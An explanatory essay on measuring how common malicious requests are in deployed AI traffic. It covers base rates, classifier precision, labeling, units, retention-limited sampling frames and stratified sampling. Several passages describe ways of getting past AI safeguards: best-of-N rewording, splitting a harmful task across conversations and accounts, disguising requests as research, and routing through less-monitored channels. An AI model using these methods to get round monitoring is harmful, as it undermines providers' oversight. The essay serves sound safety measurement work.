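# Estimating the Prevalence of Malicious Requests in Deployed AI Traffic

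## The quantities involved and why prevalence is hard to observe

Companies that offer AI models to the public screen the requests they receive. A small share of these requests is malicious, such as requests for working malware, a fraud script, or help with a weapon. The *prevalence* of malicious requests, also called the base rate, is their true share of a stated body of traffic. The *malicious total* is their true number, including both caught and missed requests. Nobody observes either quantity directly. A company can count the requests its safeguards caught, because each catch leaves a record, but missed requests are logged like ordinary conversations.

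Published enforcement figures have this gap. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The reversals, about one for every ten appeals, are some evidence about accounts that Anthropic banned wrongly. They are no evidence about accounts that it should have banned and didn't. Without that count, nobody can tell whether 11.4 million is most of the violators or a sliver of them. (Nor is every banned account malicious, since Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from regions it does not support.)

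### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical platform logs 10,000,000 conversations, of which 10,000 are malicious, so prevalence is 0.1%. A classifier, an automated system that marks each conversation as malicious or benign, flags 80% of the malicious ones and 0.2% of the benign ones. These figures count conversations, and counting messages or accounts instead would give different numbers.

| | Malicious | Benign | All |
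|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,000 | 19,980 | 27,980 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 9,970,020 | 9,972,020 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

Four rates come out of the table:

- The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that the classifier marks as malicious, rightly or wrongly: 27,980 out of 10,000,000, or 0.28%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of malicious items that it flags: 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. The literature also calls this sensitivity or recall.
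- The *false positive rate* is the share of benign items that it flags: 19,980 out of 9,990,000, or 0.2%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are malicious: 8,000 out of 27,980, or 29%.

Detection rate and precision are easy to confuse because they have the same numerator, but the company can see only precision's denominator. Before anyone reads a conversation, the company knows only the right-hand column. If its staff then read all 27,980 flagged conversations and judge each one correctly, they can fill in the top row and calculate precision, but they still don't know how many conversations in the bottom row are malicious. If that row held 72,000 malicious conversations instead of 2,000, prevalence would be 0.8% and the detection rate 10%. The company couldn't tell this from the flagged conversations, because the top row and the 29% precision would be the same.

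Reviewers can also read some unflagged conversations, but on the invented platform only about one in 5,000 of these is malicious, so a reviewer could read for weeks and find a handful. Rarity also magnifies the effect of disagreements about what counts as malicious. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the same measurement problem for users in distress. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking, and warned that at such levels small differences in method can shift the reported numbers significantly.

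Social media companies can get some help from users who report what they see. However, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work at Pinterest, notes that people under-report many harms and do not report content they went looking for. User reports help even less with private chatbot conversations, because the only person present is usually the one making the request. Some of those people also try to avoid detection. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes sophisticated actors who make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and even a human who read the full conversation might misjudge those requests.

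### How precision depends on prevalence

Write π for prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate. Out of N conversations, πN are malicious and the classifier flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the malicious part of the flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given malice into the probability of malice given a flag. Here are the results for the same classifier, with the same two error rates, at three prevalences:

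| Prevalence | Malicious and flagged | Benign and flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80,000 | 19,800 | 1.00% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 19,980 | 0.28% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 800 | 19,998 | 0.21% | 4% |

As prevalence falls, the number of malicious conversations flagged falls with it, but the number of benign conversations flagged barely changes because nearly all the traffic is benign in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that a conversation is malicious by d/f, which is 400 here. When one in a thousand conversations is malicious, a flag raises those odds from 1:999 to about 0.4:1, which is the 29%. For this classifier, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when prevalence is above about 0.25%.

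The flag rate is also a poor guide to the level of abuse. Between the second and third rows, malicious traffic falls by 90%, but the flag rate falls by only about a quarter. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because at 0.1% prevalence a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

In computer security, the argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with 1,000,000 audit records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. If it fell from 100% to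 70% at the stricter false alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, and found that several detectors of the time had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Axelsson assumed the two intrusions a day, noting that figures for real attempts were hard to get, and called the probabilities subjective and left measuring them to future work.

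Writers on AI safeguards still borrow their prevalence figures. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict an AI agent's misconduct from its early steps, uses a figure of 8% malicious queries, taken from two research collections of chatbot conversations. If a detector flags 90% of malicious queries and passes 90% of benign ones, its precision at that prevalence is 44%. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that the 8% describes users' queries, not models' behavior, and is only the closest proxy available. On the invented platform, where prevalence is 0.1%, the same detector would have a precision below 1%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision across a plausible range of base rates, since people rarely know the true one. That seems to me the right minimum standard for anyone quoting a precision figure, though a range as wide as 0.1% to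 8% leaves the precision very uncertain.

### Why prevalence matters

The most obvious use of a prevalence estimate is staffing. If a reviewer needs three minutes per flagged conversation, the platform's 27,980 flags take about 1,400 hours to review. At a prevalence of 1%, the same classifier would produce 99,800 flags and nearly 5,000 hours of work. At 0.01%, it would still produce about 1,040 hours of work, of which 40 would go to malicious conversations. Reviewers who see 25 false alarms for every real one may stop taking alarms seriously, as Axelsson worried security officers would. Such ratios are not unusual. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of traffic.

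Prevalence also affects where to set the threshold. Most classifiers give each request a score, and the company chooses the score above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more malicious requests but blocks more benign ones. Whether lowering it is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does, how much harm a wrongful block does, and how likely a request near the threshold is to be malicious. If malicious requests become ten times rarer, the odds that a request is malicious fall about tenfold at every score.

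Anthropic faced this choice when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, the company accepted many false positives, blocking a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model in the company's tests. A severe enough harm can justify a wide margin at almost any prevalence. But without an estimate of prevalence, the company cannot work out how many legitimate users it turns away for each malicious one it stops.

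It is also hard to judge whether a safeguard works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that blocks attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The system therefore caught at most 5 malicious queries in every 10,000, but an unknown number could have gone undetected. In separate testing, hired attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it does not establish a detection rate for live traffic, where the mix of attackers and methods is different.

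Of the hate speech Facebook removed in 2021, its systems found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. The denominator is removed content, so this is not a detection rate, although it looks like one. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, conceded that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued for judging the company by prevalence, then about 0.05% of content views. The invented platform could produce the same 97% with a detection rate of 80%. If users reported 247 of the 2,000 conversations that its classifier missed, the classifier would account for 8,000 of 8,247 confirmed cases.

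Finally, a company needs to know prevalence to tell more abuse from better detection. Suppose the platform's confirmed catches rise from 8,000 to 9,000. The number of malicious requests could have grown from 10,000 to 11,250 while the classifier still caught 80% of them, or it could have stayed at 10,000 while the classifier's catch rate rose from 80% to 90%.

### Sources of evidence

The most direct way to estimate prevalence is to draw a random sample of conversations from the logs, label each one, and calculate the share that is malicious. This assumes that the logs cover the traffic of interest and that the labels are right. Even a low error rate can distort the estimate when malicious requests are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true prevalence is 0.1% and a labeler wrongly marks 0.1% of benign items as malicious, about half of the measured positives are false.

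Classifier counts cover all the traffic and take little extra work. An analyst can subtract the expected false positives and scale up for the missed requests, but this requires estimates of both error rates, often from a test set, and the assumption that they hold on live traffic. Because 19,980 of the platform's 27,980 flags are false, a modest error in the false positive rate would change the prevalence estimate a lot.

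Other methods use aggregate patterns and need no labels on the live conversations. For example, the analyst can take the distributions of classifier scores typical of malicious and benign traffic and find the mixture of the two that best fits the overall distribution. This assumes that malicious conversations still look the way they did when the analyst learned their pattern, which stops being true when attackers change their methods.

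Another way to estimate the total number of malicious requests is to compare what a classifier and a separate team of investigators find in the same traffic. The fewer finds they share, the larger the hidden total is likely to be. The simplest version of this method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both catch the clumsy attackers and miss the careful ones, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

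That leaves operational records: bans, investigations and reports to authorities. They can establish that a kind of abuse exists and how it works, often in great detail. They show a trend in prevalence only if effort, rules and reporting habits stayed the same, and a level only if the recorded cases represent the rest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cautions that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Reporting habits do change. *The work never stops*, from NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, attributes a shift in its child sex trafficking reports directly to a new reporting law. Companies also mean different things by the same entry, as Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* finds for the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form. Amazon alone filed hundreds of thousands of reports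 with a generative AI component in the first half of 2025.

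## What counts as one malicious request, and in which traffic

The invented platform has 10,000 malicious conversations by assumption. A real company has to make three choices before its prevalence is defined. It has to decide what makes an item malicious (the label), what counts as one item (the unit), and which logged traffic the sample can come from (the *sampling frame*). The result applies only to that traffic. Two companies with identical users could choose differently and publish figures that differ by a factor of ten.

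### The label

"Malicious" can describe a sender who intends harm, a request that breaks the provider's rules, or text that is dangerous no matter who asked for it. All three are present when a criminal asks for ransomware and gets it. If the model refuses, the intent and the violation remain, but there is no dangerous text. A novelist who asks for working malware to make a scene realistic breaks the rules without meaning harm. A fraudster who asks for a polite payment reminder to send to a victim means harm, but a reader of the request would see no broken rule.

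Suppose the platform's 10,000 malicious conversations are those whose senders intend harm. Of these, 7,000 ask for something plainly prohibited, such as ransomware. The other 3,000 are *dual-use*, meaning they ask for help that also has legitimate uses, such as finding weaknesses in software. Testers, hobbyists and researchers send 2,000 benign conversations that ask for the same prohibited things, and another 60,000 benign conversations make the same dual-use requests. The model refuses 90% of the prohibited requests.

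| What the label covers | Conversations | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sender intends harm | 10,000 | 0.10% |
| Request is plainly prohibited | 9,000 | 0.09% |
| Request is prohibited or dual-use | 72,000 | 0.72% |
| Model supplies prohibited material | 900 | 0.009% |

Counting conversations with harmful intent gives almost the same prevalence as counting those with prohibited requests, but only 7,000 conversations fall in both groups. A company that used prohibited requests to measure harmful intent would get nearly the right total, but it would include 2,000 conversations without harmful intent and miss 3,000 that had it.

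Real rules have the same difficulty. For the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited (such as developing malware), high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign (such as debugging). Penetration testing, in which a specialist breaks into a system to find its weaknesses, is high-risk dual-use. Anthropic explains that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A reviewer usually can't establish either from the text. Even the prohibited category is an imperfect measure of malice, because defenders regularly use some of the techniques in it, such as evading security software. These classifiers don't cover fraud without a cyber element, so a count of their flags would omit it.

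OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer about to fix the code or from someone looking for a way to break in. For dual-use work, the cyber abuse policy that OpenAI applies to approved security users refers to malicious intent and missing authorization, so a reviewer needs facts from outside the conversation to apply it. Asking the user doesn't settle the matter, because an attacker can claim to be a tester. Requests about biology can be ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

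One response is to judge only the content of a request. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, from the AI security company Irregular, argues that refusal policies built on topic bans, stated intent or lists of offensive capabilities can produce inconsistent decisions, and proposes a framework based on content instead. That may well be a better way to decide what a model should refuse, but it changes what a prevalence estimate measures. If the dual-use requests in the table have identical wording, a content rule has to count all 63,000 as malicious or none of them.

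Safety testers complicate the count further. Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 (prompts that get around its safeguards) through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, so some of the most attack-like text on the live model comes from people the company asked to look for weaknesses. Anthropic can exclude testers whose accounts it knows, but it can't easily exclude a hobbyist who tries the same prompts out of curiosity and never reports anything.

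Flags don't settle which requests are malicious, because they depend on where the company draws the boundary. The question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's filter, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to divert fewer requests, anyone using diversions to measure biological misuse would have recorded a huge drop, even if users had kept asking the same questions.

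A workable label has to be based on evidence that reviewers have. For example, a company could count a conversation as malicious if a trained reviewer, who sees it and the account's previous 30 days, thinks the sender more likely than not intends harm. It could put ambiguous dual-use requests in a separate class. The invented platform would then report 0.09% prohibited and another 0.63% unclear, which reflects what the reviewers know better than a single number would. The company also has to specify which date's policy applies. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues define a violation by the policy in effect on the day of measurement, so a policy change can alter the measured prevalence even when the content hasn't changed.

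### Disagreement between reviewers

Reviewers who apply the same written rule still disagree, and simple agreement rates hide how much this matters when malicious requests are rare. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 10,000,000 conversations and mark 10,000 as malicious, but only 5,000 of those are the same. They disagree about 10,000 conversations, so they agree on 99.9% of the traffic. But they agree on only a third of the 15,000 conversations that at least one of them marked. Prevalence is 0.05% if the company requires both reviewers to agree and 0.15% if one is enough. Cohen's kappa is a much better warning of this disagreement than the simple agreement rate because it discounts the agreement expected by chance. It is about 0.5 here, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

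Disputed items tend to be borderline. Dobi and colleagues report that when Pinterest's policy experts check the false positives of their automated labeler, they typically find borderline material and rarely find plainly benign content. Pinterest still treats these as errors because its metric follows the written policy, and it validates the automated measurements against a majority vote of three human labels. A majority vote removes careless mistakes and individual quirks, but it helps much less with judging intent, because all three people read the same ambiguous request and none of them knows what the requester intended.

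Specialists disagree too. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether a reply was desirable, so these figures don't measure agreement on which conversations to count. Still, they are some reason to expect that experts who label sensitive conversations will also disagree on many of the hard cases.

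### The unit

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request, often hundreds of times, until a version gets past the safeguards. One user might send 200 variations of a request for ransomware, each in a new conversation. Another might seek the same ransomware by splitting the job into 40 messages that each look like routine programming, spread over eight conversations and four accounts.

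| Unit | User who retries 200 times | User who splits the task, items judged alone | User who splits the task, items judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| Conversations | 200 | 0 | 8 |
| Accounts | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| People | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These two people want the same thing, and the careful one is probably more dangerous, but the persistent one will dominate any count of individual messages or conversations. If 25 persistent users produced 5,000 of the platform's 10,000 malicious conversations, and 5,000 other people produced one each, banning the 25 would halve the prevalence among conversations but reduce the number of malicious people by only half a percent.

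Providers describe split tasks as a real problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, and mentions bad actors who coordinate across accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which a person asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A reviewer who reads either conversation alone could reasonably label it benign, and sampling more single conversations would not correct that error.

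Counting accounts instead of requests reduces the effect of retries, but an account doesn't always correspond to one person. A business that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may send thousands of customers' requests through one account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports attempted misuse involving stolen enterprise credentials, where the legitimate owner and the thief share an account. Counting people would be best for many purposes, but logs don't reliably identify them, so an analyst has to link accounts through clues such as payment details, and will sometimes link strangers' accounts or fail to link accounts that belong to the same person.

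Changing the unit also changes the classifier's error rates. The platform's classifier flags 0.2% of benign conversations. If its errors are independent, a benign account with 100 conversations has an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) of being flagged at least once, so counting every flagged account would include many innocent heavy users. The detection rate also rises. A malicious user with five conversations would almost certainly be flagged at least once if misses were independent, but that is doubtful because a classifier that misses one version of a prompt may well miss the next four.

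Account and user figures need a time period too. If 0.1% of users make a malicious request in a given week and the user base is stable, the share over four weeks could be 0.1%, if the same people make such requests every week, or almost 0.4%, if different people do each week.

### OpenAI's estimates for users and messages

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 are a rare case in which a provider published prevalence by both user and message. They concern people who may be in distress. These are sensitive conversations, not malicious ones, but the counting problem is the same. The figures from OpenAI are:

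| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A user counts if any message that week qualifies, while most of that user's other messages may be about something else. If the average active user sends m messages a week, and each affected user sends an average of k qualifying messages, then:

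message share = user share × k/m

For psychosis and mania, k/m is 0.01/0.07, so an affected user's qualifying messages would amount to about a seventh of an average user's weekly total. If OpenAI rounded both figures to the nearest hundredth of a percent, k/m could be anywhere from about 1/15 to 1/4.

The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the message and user figures use different definitions as well as different units. The message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, while the user figure covers only explicit signs of potential planning or intent. Under the broader definition, the share of users would presumably be above 0.15%, by an unknown amount. The rows also can't be added together, since some users and messages show signs of more than one type of risk.

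OpenAI warns that small differences in method can move figures this low, and acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful fraction of the relevant conversations. It says the estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods, and that later measurements may not be directly comparable. A future rise from 0.07% to 0.10% would therefore be weak evidence that more users were in distress, unless OpenAI also reran the old method on the new traffic.

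### Views on social platforms

Social media companies often use a different unit, the view. Dobi and colleagues define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content on a given day. If C is the number of views an item received, and Y is 1 for a violating item and 0 for any other, then:

prevalence = ΣCY / ΣC

Suppose a site has 1,000,000 posts with 100,000,000 views in total, and 10,000 of the posts break the rules but receive 50,000 views. Those posts are 1% of all posts but account for 0.05% of views. Counting by views weights each post by how often it was seen, which makes sense if the harm comes from people seeing it.

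Chatbot traffic has no good equivalent of views. The viewer of a malicious reply is usually the person who asked for it, and the victims are elsewhere. One conversation might produce a scam message that reaches 100,000 people, but the provider would log only one reader. View-based figures also describe what got past enforcement. If a site removes a post before anyone sees it, the post adds nothing to prevalence, whereas a malicious request still counts if the model refuses it. Facebook's 2021 figure of 0.05% for hate speech is therefore not a benchmark for the share of chatbot requests that are malicious. A closer analogue would be the share of replies in which the model supplied harmful material, which is 0.009% on the invented platform.

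### The sampling frame

Which conversations a company can sample depends on how they reach the model and on terms that changed several times during 2026.

Consumer app traffic is the easiest to measure. Anthropic retained prompts and replies from its free and paid consumer plans before it extended retention to more business customers. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention terms do not apply to Free, Plus, Go and Pro users of ChatGPT.

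Businesses mostly connect through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. Approved customers can choose Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, both of which exclude customer content from those logs. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also impose "Safety Retention" on specific customers and models to investigate or prevent severe risks, which lets its staff read content that its classifiers flag. Both exceptions preserve suspicious material, so they can help confirm that flagged requests were malicious but provide very little evidence about malicious requests that went undetected.

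Anthropic's standard terms create a similar imbalance over time. Anthropic deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days, with some exceptions, but it may keep flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The same periods apply to flagged chats in its consumer apps. If the invented platform deleted all unflagged conversations after 30 days, its older logs would consist of the 27,980 flagged ones. Of these, 29% would be malicious, compared with 0.1% of the original traffic, and the logs would contain none of the 2,000 malicious conversations that were not flagged. A company that wants a random sample under such terms has to draw it before the unflagged conversations are deleted.

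Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention for its most capable models because, it says, some attacks are visible only across many requests. By November 9, the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* included Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding Mythos models. Other Claude models kept their existing terms. Under a temporary arrangement, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

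By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations, and human review goes through a controlled path, for example when an automated system flags something. In a prevalence study, people need to read ordinary, unflagged conversations, at least to check an automated labeler's work. Access rules designed to protect privacy may rule this out even when the conversations have been retained.

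Newer systems give the developer less access to the data. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse and send flags directly to the customer's staff. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but not the underlying text. A developer can then count alerts but can't check them, or look for misuse they missed, unless the customer shares more. The customer could label a random sample of its own traffic and share only the totals. This would provide much of the missing information without exposing any conversations, though it would depend on many customers applying the same label in the same way.

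OpenAI also has terms under which it stores the content itself, encrypted and closed to human review unless the law requires such review. For at least one API service under these terms, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated safety review. If that sample were random, OpenAI could use an automated labeler to estimate prevalence, but its staff could not ordinarily read the conversations to check how often the labeler was wrong.

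Third-party clouds are another gap. Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, does not share customers' content with those developers, according to AWS's *Data retention*. By default, AWS keeps prompts and replies for the Fable models for up to 30 days and may review them itself, but it retains nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. Microsoft likewise does not give OpenAI access to prompts sent to the OpenAI models it hosts. Microsoft's abuse monitoring may sample a customer's traffic for review, but only after detecting signs of abuse, so the sample does not represent ordinary traffic. For customers with modified monitoring, Microsoft stores nothing for human review and cautions that it may detect abuse less accurately.

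Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own hardware. The developer doesn't receive those requests, so it has no log of them. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many models capable of cyber work, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

Providers cannot have people read a sample of requests from zero-retention traffic or from models that users run themselves. For zero-retention traffic, a provider could in principle label random requests automatically as they arrive and keep only the counts, but it would have to trust those labels. It can also count the flags raised by real-time classifiers, which Anthropic continues to run on this traffic.

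Suppose the invented platform handles another 5,000,000 conversations under zero retention, besides its 10,000,000 logged ones. If 0.01% of the unlogged conversations are malicious, prevalence across all 15,000,000 is 0.07%. If 1% are, it is 0.4%. Even if the company labeled every logged conversation perfectly, it could not tell which figure is right. If the classifier flags 13,990 of the unlogged conversations, the same rate as in the logged traffic, the same error rates would imply 5,000 malicious conversations. But if these customers do a lot of legitimate security work that raises the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.28%, there might be almost none.

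Zero-retention customers may be safer than average, since they are often large regulated companies that had to apply for the terms, but attackers could use stolen credentials, and careful attackers may look for routes with less monitoring. If a provider's stricter safeguards drive attackers to downloadable models, prevalence in its logs will fall even if the total amount of abuse does not. Growth in benign traffic also lowers prevalence. If one business customer started sending 10,000,000 automated requests for product descriptions through the logged API, and the platform counted each as a conversation, prevalence would halve to 0.05% even though the number of malicious conversations stayed the same.

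## Random and stratified sampling of traffic

Suppose the hypothetical platform has defined "malicious" and chosen its sampling frame, and its reviewers never make mistakes. The remaining difficulty with a random sample is that malicious conversations are rare, so the estimate depends on the few that reviewers happen to find.

### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every logged conversation has the same chance of selection. If the platform samples 10,000 conversations this way, its reviewers will find about 10 malicious ones. Finding exactly 10 gives an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the malicious total could be anywhere from about 5,000 to 18,000. Reviewing the sample takes 500 hours at three minutes per conversation.

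The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many malicious conversations reviewers find. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(π(1 − π)/n) for a sample of n. When π is small, dividing by π gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(nπ), where nπ is the number of malicious conversations that reviewers expect to find. Finding 10 gives a relative standard error of 32%, and finding 100 gives 10%. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so getting within 20% of the truth requires finding roughly 100. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, gives the same figure when describing how YouTube measures violating videos.

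Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculate how many random labels this requires at different prevalences:

| Prevalence | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 | 152,122 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 | 1,535,047 |

The platform would need about 96,000 labels, or 4,800 hours of reading, to get within 20% of the true prevalence. A platform with a hundred times the traffic and the same prevalence would need almost the same number, because total traffic matters only when the sample is a large share of it.

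Liu reports that uniform samples usually contain no videos that violate YouTube's rarer policies. Such a sample still gives an upper limit on prevalence, though it doesn't show that prevalence is zero. If the prevalence of malicious conversations is π, the chance that n random conversations are all benign is (1 − π)^n, or about e^(−nπ). This falls to 5% when nπ is about 3, so any prevalence above 3/n would produce an all-benign sample less than 5% of the time. The 95% upper limit on prevalence after finding no malicious conversations among n labeled ones is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*.

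Suppose that 10 of the platform's 10 million conversations are serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 10,000 would miss all ten about 99% of the time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on their number would then be 3,000. To lower that limit to 10, the platform would have to label more than 2.5 million conversations and find no attempts among them. Random sampling is therefore impractical for harms this rare, even if it is useful for measuring fraud or malware.

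All this assumes that the platform samples individual conversations. Sampling whole accounts would help reviewers judge intent and notice split tasks, but a few heavy abusers could then dominate the result. In the earlier case, 25 users produced 200 malicious conversations each and 5,000 other people produced one each. A random 1% of accounts would include about 50 of the one-time offenders and would have a 78% chance of including none of the 25 heavy abusers. If it included none, the platform would estimate about 5,000 malicious conversations. If it included one, the estimate would be about 25,000. The method is right on average, but neither estimate is close to the true total of 10,000.

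### Stratifying by flag status

The platform already knows one useful thing about each conversation before anyone reads it, which is whether the classifier flagged it. In stratified sampling, the platform divides the traffic into strata, samples each at its own rate and adds up the results. If stratum h has N_h conversations, of which reviewers label n_h and find a share p̂_h to be malicious, then:

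estimated malicious total = Σ N_h p̂_h

variance of the estimate = Σ N_h² σ_h² / n_h

Here σ_h is the standard deviation of the label within the stratum, √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the true malicious share. It's largest when half the conversations are malicious and close to zero when almost none are. (The variance formula leaves out a small correction that matters only when reviewers read much of a stratum.)

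The platform now has to divide a fixed number of labels, n, between the strata. One more label in stratum h reduces the variance by about N_h²σ_h²/n_h². If that reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the platform could gain by moving a label there, so the best division makes the reductions equal. This means that N_hσ_h/n_h is the same in every stratum, which gives:

n_h = n × N_hσ_h / Σ N_kσ_k

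Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, after Jerzy Neyman's work in 1934. A stratum gets more labels if it is larger or more mixed. On the platform:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (N) | 27,980 | 9,972,020 |
| Malicious share | 28.6% | 0.020% |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.452 | 0.0142 |
| N × σ | 12,640 | 141,210 |
| Labels, out of 10,000 | about 820 | about 9,180 |

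Unflagged conversations get 92% of the labels, even though only one in 5,000 of them is malicious. It is much harder to predict whether a flagged conversation is malicious, but there are 356 unflagged conversations for each flagged one, so the rare malicious conversations that were not flagged account for most of the uncertainty about the total.

With this allocation, the standard error falls from about 3,160 conversations to 1,540, or from 32% of the malicious total to 15%. A simple random sample would need about 42,000 labels to do as well. Giving each stratum 5,000 labels would result in a standard error of 20%. Labeling all 27,980 flagged conversations on top of the 9,180 unflagged ones would barely help, because the standard error would still be nearly 15%.

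### How a handful of misses decides the result

Those 9,180 unflagged labels will contain about two of the 2,000 malicious conversations that the classifier missed. Each one found stands for about 1,090 conversations, so the estimate moves in large steps. If the platform has the 8,000 flagged malicious conversations exactly right, the possible results look like this:

| Misses found | How often this happens | Estimated missed conversations | Implied detection rate |
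|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 29% | about 1,090 | 88% |
| 2 | 27% | about 2,170 | 79% |
| 3 | 17% | about 3,260 | 71% |

If two careful teams followed the same plan on the same traffic, one could report that the classifier is perfect and the other that it misses nearly three in ten malicious requests.

Finding zero misses is especially misleading because the usual variance formula then gives the unflagged stratum zero uncertainty. The platform would report a malicious total of about 8,000, give or take 870, and the true figure of 10,000 would be well outside the interval. The rule of three is much better here because it gives an upper limit of 3/9,180 of the unflagged traffic, or about 3,260 missed conversations. A sample with no misses is therefore compatible with a detection rate of 71%.

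Liu found the same problem in a simulation, where the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk stratum produced no positives. For YouTube's videos, Liu favors a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which in effect adds imaginary observations to each stratum so that a zero count no longer implies certainty. In a test on artificial data resembling YouTube's, ordinary intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000.

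A classifier's score can help more than its yes-or-no flag. Suppose 1,500 of the platform's 2,000 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged conversations that scored just below the threshold. If the platform makes those conversations a third stratum and reallocates its 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 9.5%. But about 7,400 of the labels still go to the lowest-scoring traffic, which holds the other 500 misses. There is a 69% chance that reviewers will find none of them, and finding one would add more than 1,300 to the estimate. The misses just below the threshold are now easy to count, and the remaining uncertainty is about attackers whose requests get low scores, who may well be the ones the company most wants to know about.

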